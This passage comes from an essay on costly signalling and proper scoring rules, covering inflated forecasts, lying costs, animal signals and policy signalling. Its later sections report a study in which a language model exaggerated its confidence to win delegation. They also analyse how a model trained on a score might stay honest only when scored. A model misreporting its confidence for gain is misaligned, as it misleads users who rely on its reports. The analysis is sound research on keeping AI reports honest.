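| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |

Every strictly proper scoring rule satisfies single crossing. A higher report lowers the penalty if the project succeeds and raises it if the project fails, so raising a report is more favorable to an agent who thinks success is more likely. Absolute error satisfies it for the same reason, even though it rewards extreme reports. Single crossing therefore allows reports to separate weak projects from strong ones, but it doesn't make the reports honest.

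A flat fee fails the test. If the designer charged 0.03 for every claim of at least 0.6, all the agents would pay it to gain 0.04, and if the fee were 0.05, none would. Requiring a long written justification for every strong claim has the same flaw if an agent with a weak project can write one as easily as an agent with a strong project.

### An equilibrium with inflated reports

Suppose η = 1 and the coordinator, expecting agents to exaggerate, funds only projects with a report of at least 0.8. An agent with belief q below 0.8 has to overstate it by 0.8 − q to win funding. This is worthwhile only if (0.8 − q)² is no more than 0.04, so q must be at least 0.6.

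- Agents with beliefs from 0.6 to 0.8 report 0.8 and win funding.
- Agents with beliefs above 0.8 report honestly and win funding.
- Agents with beliefs below 0.6 report honestly and go without.

The coordinator funds the same projects it would fund if it could see q, and gains the full 0.08 per project. With the same penalty, a coordinator that took reports at face value would gain only 0.060.

These reports are informative but not calibrated. Agents who report exactly 0.8 believe, on average, that their projects have a 0.7 chance of success, so only 70 percent of those projects succeed. The agents would fail a calibration test even though their reports give this coordinator all the information it needs. Someone else who took the same reports literally would be too optimistic.

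Exaggerating imposes a real loss on the agents, as education does on Spence's productive workers. An agent that believes 0.7 takes an extra penalty of 0.01 because the coordinator would turn down an honest report of 0.7. For an agent at 0.6, the extra penalty is 0.04, which cancels its whole gain. The average extra penalty among agents that exaggerate is about 0.013.

For other penalty weights, the coordinator should require a report of 0.6 + √(0.04/η). Reports can't exceed 1, so this works only if η is at least 0.25. Below that, the best the coordinator can do is require a report of 1, and some agents with beliefs below 0.6 will still report 1.

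| Penalty weight (η) | Required report | Beliefs that win funding | Coordinator's gain per project | Gain if it takes reports at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 1.00 | 0.20 and above | 0 | −0.100 |
| 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.50 and above | 0.075 | −0.045 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.60 and above | 0.080 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 and above | 0.080 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.60 and above | 0.080 | 0.075 |

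So the same penalty of 0.25 can make the reports worth everything or nothing, depending on whether the coordinator knows about it and adjusts.

### Reports the coordinator doesn't expect

In the equilibrium with a requirement of 0.8, no agent sends a report between 0.6 and 0.8. This equilibrium holds only if the coordinator would refuse a report of, say, 0.7, and refusing makes sense only if it thinks the beliefs behind such a report average no more than 0.6.

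One way to justify that belief is to ask which agent would be most willing to try a report of 0.7. An agent at 0.6 gains from trying it if the chance of funding is above 25 percent, and every other agent would need a higher chance. If the coordinator attributes the report to the agent at 0.6, the coordinator is indifferent about funding the project and so can refuse.

Farrell's test for new claims gives a different result. If the coordinator would fund a report of 0.7, only agents with beliefs between 0.5 and 0.75 would gain by sending it. Their average belief is 0.625, so the coordinator would want to fund them. The claim is credible, so the test rejects the equilibrium.

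Any requirement from 0.7 to 0.8 can be an equilibrium if the coordinator is sceptical of lower reports, but only 0.7 passes Farrell's test. Under it, agents with beliefs from 0.5 to 0.7 all report 0.7. Their average belief is 0.6, so the coordinator is just willing to fund them. Averaged over all projects, the coordinator gains 0.075 per project.

A coordinator that learns from experience would probably end up at 0.7 as well. Suppose it starts by requiring 0.6 and raises the requirement whenever the lowest reports it funds lose money. Agents raise their reports to match, and the losses stop once the requirement reaches 0.7. To get the last 0.005 per project, the designer has to fix the requirement at 0.8 in advance. With a fixed rule, the coordinator also doesn't have to interpret unexpected reports.

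### Inflated language in general

Kartik finds this kind of exaggeration, which he calls inflated language, in a broader class of games. In his main worked example, the sender's lying cost is k times the squared distance between the truth and the claim. The expected cost of misreporting under a Brier penalty has the same form, with η in place of k, even though the designer never observes the agent's belief.

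The sender in this model wants a slightly higher action than the receiver does, like the agent in the budget version of the running example, whose bias b was 0.1. With k = 1, an agent that believes 0.5 claims about 0.6, and the coordinator infers that its belief is 0.5. An honest report would reduce the agent's penalty by 0.01. But the coordinator would then infer a belief of about 0.4 and set too low a budget, which would increase the agent's loss by 0.03.

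Each agent has to claim more than agents with lower beliefs do, but no claim can exceed 1. In this example, agents with beliefs above about 0.86 all claim 1. Kartik proves that no lying cost, however high, separates every sender in an equilibrium where senders with better information make higher claims. As k rises, though, the group claiming 1 shrinks and claims move closer to the truth.

He also compares communication with delegation, where the coordinator lets the agent choose the budget. These are the coordinator's expected losses in the budget example, calculated from his formulas.

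| Arrangement | Coordinator's expected loss |
|---|---|
| Cheap talk, most informative equilibrium | 0.031 |
| Agent chooses the budget | 0.010 |
| Reports with a lying cost, k = 0.25 | 0.0045 |
| Reports with a lying cost, k = 1 | 0.0002 |

Without a penalty, the coordinator does better by delegating the decision than by relying on communication. But Kartik's calculations for this kind of example show that communication does better than delegation at every level of bias once k reaches 0.25.

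He also considers senders who can stay silent at no cost. His equilibria still hold if the receiver treats silence as a sign that the sender has the worst possible information. A coordinator whose agents may decline to forecast should therefore interpret a refusal the same way.

### How small the penalty can be

*Truth and Deception* (2026) finds, surprisingly, that communication in its model becomes fully revealing as the lying cost shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Kartik mentions a similar result that he and his co-authors proved earlier for senders with no upper limit on what they can claim. Such a sender can always exaggerate further until the cost is large enough to matter.

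Probabilities can't exceed 1, so this doesn't carry over to the Brier penalty. In the running example, the coordinator gains nothing from the reports if η is 0.0625 or less.

The log score behaves differently because its penalty for failure grows without limit as the report approaches 1. At η = 0.0625, a coordinator that required a report of 0.96 would separate the projects at exactly 0.6 and gain the full 0.08. At η = 0.01, it would have to require a report of about 0.99999 to do the same.

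A language model may not learn to treat such extreme reports differently from a plain "certain". If the designer caps reports at 0.99 to avoid enormous penalties, the minimum weight for exact separation rises to about 0.034, still well below the 0.25 needed with the Brier score.

### When honesty costs nothing extra

A designer can also aim for honest reports instead of inflated ones, for example by subtracting what the agent gains from being funded. Honest agents then incur no penalty for exaggeration. People disagree about whether such a report is still a costly signal.

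*Communication with endogenous deception costs* (Eilat and Neeman, 2023) gives an example of this situation. An event has a probability of one third, and the sender knows whether it will happen. The receiver acts if it thinks the event has a probability of at least one half, and the sender gains 1 if the receiver acts. If the sender can deceive without penalty, the receiver ignores the sender and never acts.

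Now suppose the sender receives a penalty for deception equal to the distance between the belief its message creates and the belief it should have created. Falsely announcing the event moves the receiver's belief from 0 to 1, so the penalty is 1, which cancels the sender's gain. Honest messages are then an equilibrium in which the sender is never penalized.

A deception cost depends on what the receiver believes after the report, whereas Kartik's cost depends on the literal claim. In the inflated equilibrium, the coordinator correctly infers that a report of 0.8 comes from a belief between 0.6 and 0.8, so a deception cost would be zero. A Brier penalty would still penalize the agents for exaggerating.

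#### The view that signals have to be expensive

The biologist Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle is the best-known argument that signals must be costly to send. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* summarizes it as the claim that communication between animals with conflicting interests requires the signal itself to carry a significant cost. The usual example is the peacock's tail, which supposedly only a healthy male can maintain.

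John Maynard Smith illustrated the handicap principle with the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a child can signal how needy it is. In his version, completely honest signals were stable only if sending them was fairly harmful to the child. Alan Grafen gave the principle a general mathematical form in 1990.

On this view, the inflated report of 0.8 is a costly signal because it adds to the penalty of agents with beliefs from 0.6 to 0.8. An honest report is not a costly signal if it adds nothing to the agent's penalty.

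#### The view that the cost of deviating is enough

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, argue that the cost of false signals keeps signalling honest, and that the cost of the signals animals actually use can be close to zero. In their simplest example, an animal can signal any quality up to its true quality at no cost but dies if it signals more, so every animal signals its true quality and incurs no cost.

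They also show that a less drastic, smooth cost function works, as long as it rises sharply just above the truth.

Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, also show that honest signals can be cost-free in the Sir Philip Sidney game, and that everyone is better off with them than with the costly signals studied earlier. *The Handicap Principle*, a critical history of the idea, argues that Grafen's equations restrict only the marginal cost, the extra cost of a slightly stronger signal. His conclusion that honest signals are costly relied on a separate assumption that the worst signallers bear no cost. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, likewise attribute honesty to the potential cost of cheating.

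Even the peacock's train is a doubtful example of a costly signal. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* cites evidence that the train doesn't hinder movement and that males with longer trains take off faster.

The running example gives another reason to prefer this view. As η rises from 1 to 4 to 100, the share of agents that exaggerate falls from 20 to 10 to 2 percent, and each of them still loses 0.013 on average. The total loss therefore shrinks as the penalty gets heavier, while the coordinator's gain stays at 0.08. If a signal counted as costly only through the losses agents actually incur, a heavier penalty would make these reports less of a costly signal, even though the coordinator has just as much reason to act on them.

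Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* defines costly signalling broadly, as a situation where some messages are easier to send for people with favourable information. This definition covers both cases, and a designer who wants to know whether a coordinator can learn from a report should use it. For readers who associate the term with waste, "misreporting is costly" is clearer.

Whichever meaning the designer uses, the size of the agent's penalty is not evidence of honesty. Cronk points out in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena* that some costs signallers bear do not keep them honest. One such cost is the part of a Brier penalty that comes from a project's own uncertainty.

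#### What this means for a proper score

In Lachmann and colleagues' analysis, an honest signal is stable only if the extra cost of sending a slightly stronger signal matches the extra benefit. If an agent benefits from reporting a slightly higher forecast, a smooth proper score can't meet this condition, because it barely penalizes tiny exaggerations. The designer has to either remove the benefit or accept inflated reports and allow for the inflation when interpreting them.

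Lachmann and colleagues compare peacocks with sparrows, whose dark throat patches indicate how well they fight. The patches cost almost nothing to produce, but other sparrows attack birds whose patches exaggerate their strength. These attacks deter exaggeration because a sparrow can quickly check whether another's patch is accurate, if necessary by starting a fight. A peahen can't check a male's genetic quality until long after she has chosen him. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict that animals use cheap signals when their interests agree or when the receiver can verify the signal, and costly ones otherwise.

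By that reasoning, forecasts don't need a wasteful signal when their outcomes are known early, but a designer has no equivalent of the fight for forecasts that nobody can check for decades.

Punishment by receivers has the further advantage of being harder for the signaller to reduce than the effort of producing a signal. Evolution favours animals that find an easier way to produce the signal, but a sparrow can't make its rivals' attacks less harmful. A scoring penalty is similar to those attacks, provided the agent can't influence the outcome or the audit.

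The drawback is that if sparrows often misread each other's patches, they will fight often even when every patch is accurate. Honest forecasters face much the same problem when the designer judges them on a few outcomes, because bad luck looks like exaggeration.

### Costs paid before and after

Political scientists divide costly signals by when the sender bears the loss. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) describes two ways a leader can convince another state that a threat is serious. The leader can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which costs money whatever happens next. Or the leader can tie their hands by making a public commitment, so that voters will punish them if they back down.

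A scoring penalty is closer to tied hands than to a sunk cost, because the agent loses nothing when it reports and a variable amount once the outcome is known. The main difference from tied hands is that a leader can choose whether to carry out a threat, whereas a forecaster shouldn't be able to choose the outcome. An agent would sink a cost if it spent part of its own budget on a pilot study before asking for funding. That spending would be informative only if pilot studies were less worthwhile for agents with weak projects.

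The two kinds of cost can also occur together. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) models mobilization as both expensive and able to raise the chance of winning a war. This combination makes bluffing possible in equilibrium, unlike in models with only one kind of cost. A designer should therefore be careful about treating a pilot study as evidence of confidence in a project if the study also improves the project.

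*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds instalment costs, which the sender pays later whatever happens, and reducible costs, which the sender pays in advance but can later offset. In its experiments, all four kinds of cost could improve credibility when they were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low.

A designer could make a scoring penalty reducible by taking a deposit from each agent and refunding it according to the forecast's accuracy. For an agent that maximizes its average reward, this is the same as an ordinary penalty. Quek's results suggest that human receivers might still find the deposit more convincing.

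### Who pays when the score is only a training reward

So far, we have assumed that the agent expects a penalty each time it reports. Many designers would apply the score only in training and then deploy the model with fixed weights. The deployed model loses no reward when it overstates its confidence, so it isn't obvious that its reports are costly signals.

#### A training loss is not a cost to the deployed model

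On a strict reading, a report is a costly signal only if its own consequences can make the sender worse off. A deployed model's reports are therefore cheap talk if nobody scores them, even if its reports were scored during training.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses an agent in this position. For each task, the agent privately knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and it reports one or the other. The user then either pays the agent a fee to do the task or does it herself. Some agents are honest and the rest maximize their fees. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails, so the only penalty for a false report is a worse reputation.

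Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium for the fee-maximizing agents in the two-period version of the game. If the user believed that every agent was honest, she would treat a failure after a confident report as bad luck. An agent could then overstate its confidence without damaging its reputation for honesty.

Reports can still be useful if enough agents are honest anyway. Suppose agents have a 90 percent chance of success on half the tasks and a 20 percent chance on the other half. The user wants to delegate a task if its chance of success is at least 60 percent. If half the agents are honest and the others always claim high confidence, 67 percent of the tasks with confident reports succeed, so she delegates them. If no agents are honest, only 55 percent succeed, so she stops delegating.

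A language model then took the agent's role and was told its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. When it had to estimate its own chances on real tasks, the incentives made its reports less calibrated and less informative.

The model's way of reporting would destroy an estimated 68 percent of what users could gain from delegating. About 71 percent of that loss comes from missing information, which even a user who understood the model's behaviour could not recover. The experiment shows that knowing the right probability isn't enough to make a model report it, but it doesn't show how a model trained on a proper score would behave.

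On this reading, reports are costly signals only if scoring continues after deployment and affects something the model responds to. The designer could keep updating the model or, if the model takes future work into account, assign that work according to past scores. Scoring a random sample of reports is enough.

#### Training selects policies as evolution selects traits

Sparrows with false throat patches do worse and leave fewer offspring, so accurate patches become common without any sparrow having to calculate the penalty for a false one. Similarly, training makes a policy, the rule by which a model chooses its responses, less likely if it earns less reward. On this reading, the coordinator can believe the reports after deployment because training with the penalty has already removed the policies that would have misreported.

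The mathematics supports part of the comparison. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a reference work connecting game theory with reinforcement learning, treats evolutionary dynamics as learning with very small steps. It also warns that a correspondence can hold while the other agents stay fixed but fail once all the agents learn at the same time.

The comparison is weakest after training ends. Evolution continues to act on sparrows, whereas nothing acts on a model with fixed weights. For the second reading to support a claim about a deployed model, several things have to be true:

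- Training included the gain from being believed. Otherwise it never selected against exaggerating for that gain.
- The model can't tell whether anyone is scoring it. A policy that is always honest and a policy that is honest only when scored earn the same reward in training, so training has no reason to prefer the first.
- The deployed model faces similar questions, with a similar gain from being believed.
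- No later training rewards the model for being believed, for example by using the approval of people who like confident answers.

A designer can't confirm all of this from the reward formula, so the second reading needs evidence from the finished model. Tests that change what the model gains from a high report are useful, especially if they look like ordinary use.

### The conditions

A designer can check the following conditions in order. The first rules out cases where there is nothing to signal. If any of the others fails, the report may still be cheap talk despite the penalty.

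1. The agent knows something that the coordinator doesn't, and it gains from the coordinator's response. If it has no such gain, a proper score can still reward accuracy, but the agent has no reason to mislead anyone.

2. The charge falls on the agent that chose the report. A penalty that depends mostly on other agents' reports barely changes what this agent will say.

3. A stronger report costs less extra for agents whose information supports it. The designer can check this on past projects by comparing how much a higher report would have added to the average penalty for strong projects and for weak ones.

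4. The coordinator knows about the charge and uses the reports. At η = 0.25 in the running example, this makes the difference between a gain of 0.08 and nothing.

5. The charge is large enough compared with the gain from being believed. With the Brier score and B = 0.04, reports become useful to a coordinator that adjusts for exaggeration once η is above 0.0625, and they separate the right projects from 0.25 upwards.

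6. An informative equilibrium exists, and learning reaches it. An individual proper score helps here because it rules out babbling in the running example. If the coordinator ignored the reports, the agents would have only the penalty to consider, so they would report honestly, and the coordinator would do better to listen.

7. The agent can't influence the outcome or whether anyone checks it. The user in Arghal and colleagues' game sees a result only if she delegates the task. An agent that expects to fail can therefore protect its record by reporting low confidence and letting her reject it.

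8. The charge governs the agent's behaviour at the time of the report. Either scoring continues, or there is good evidence that the habits formed in training have survived.

Theory gives little assurance that the sixth condition will hold. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* points out that an honest equilibrium may exist but never evolve, because senders and receivers can settle on a partly or wholly dishonest one. Garrido-Merchán discusses results showing that there can be no general guarantee that agents learning separately will reach an equilibrium.

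Simulations are somewhat more encouraging. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) describes work by Condorelli and Furlan, who trained reinforcement-learning agents in Crawford–Sobel games. The agents' messages tended to become less informative as the bias grew, as theory predicts. The designer still has to measure how informative the reports are after training.

### Applying the conditions

The table compares six arrangements on the conditions that most often distinguish them. It assumes that the agents have a stake in the decision, that the coordinator knows the rules, and that the penalty is heavy enough for an agent scored alone.

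| Arrangement | Charge on the individual | Single crossing | Result the agent can't influence | Charge in force when reporting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free talk | None | No | None | No | Cheap talk |
| Calibration penalty only | Yes | Only for the average of a group of reports | Yes | Yes | Supports claims about averages, not about single projects |
| Individual proper score | Yes | Yes | Yes, if losing projects are also checked | Yes | Costly signal |
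| Score on the pooled forecast | Shared | Weak | Yes | Yes | Usually cheap talk with a penalty attached |
| Peer prediction | Yes | Only if enough peers are honest | No, because agents' reports determine the score | Yes | Costly signal only in an honest equilibrium |
| Proper score in training only | During training | During training | Yes | No | Costly signal in training, and a habit to be tested afterwards |

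Free talk can still be informative when the agents' interests are close enough to the coordinator's, but no cost is responsible for that.

An agent may incur no calibration penalty for a false claim about a weak project, because it can pool that project with a stronger one, as Guo and Shmaya's sender does.

A pooled score can qualify if the designer raises the weight enough, but the rewards then depend more on luck.

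For peer prediction, single crossing depends on how the other agents report. In the two-signal example with an honest peer, saying "high" instead of "low" raises the expected score by 0.271 for an agent that saw "high" and lowers it by 0.271 for one that saw "low", a difference of 0.54. This difference shrinks in proportion to the share of peers who always say "high". If they all do, each report has the same expected score whichever signal the agent saw, so the coordinator can't learn anything from the agents' choices, even though different reports still earn different rewards.
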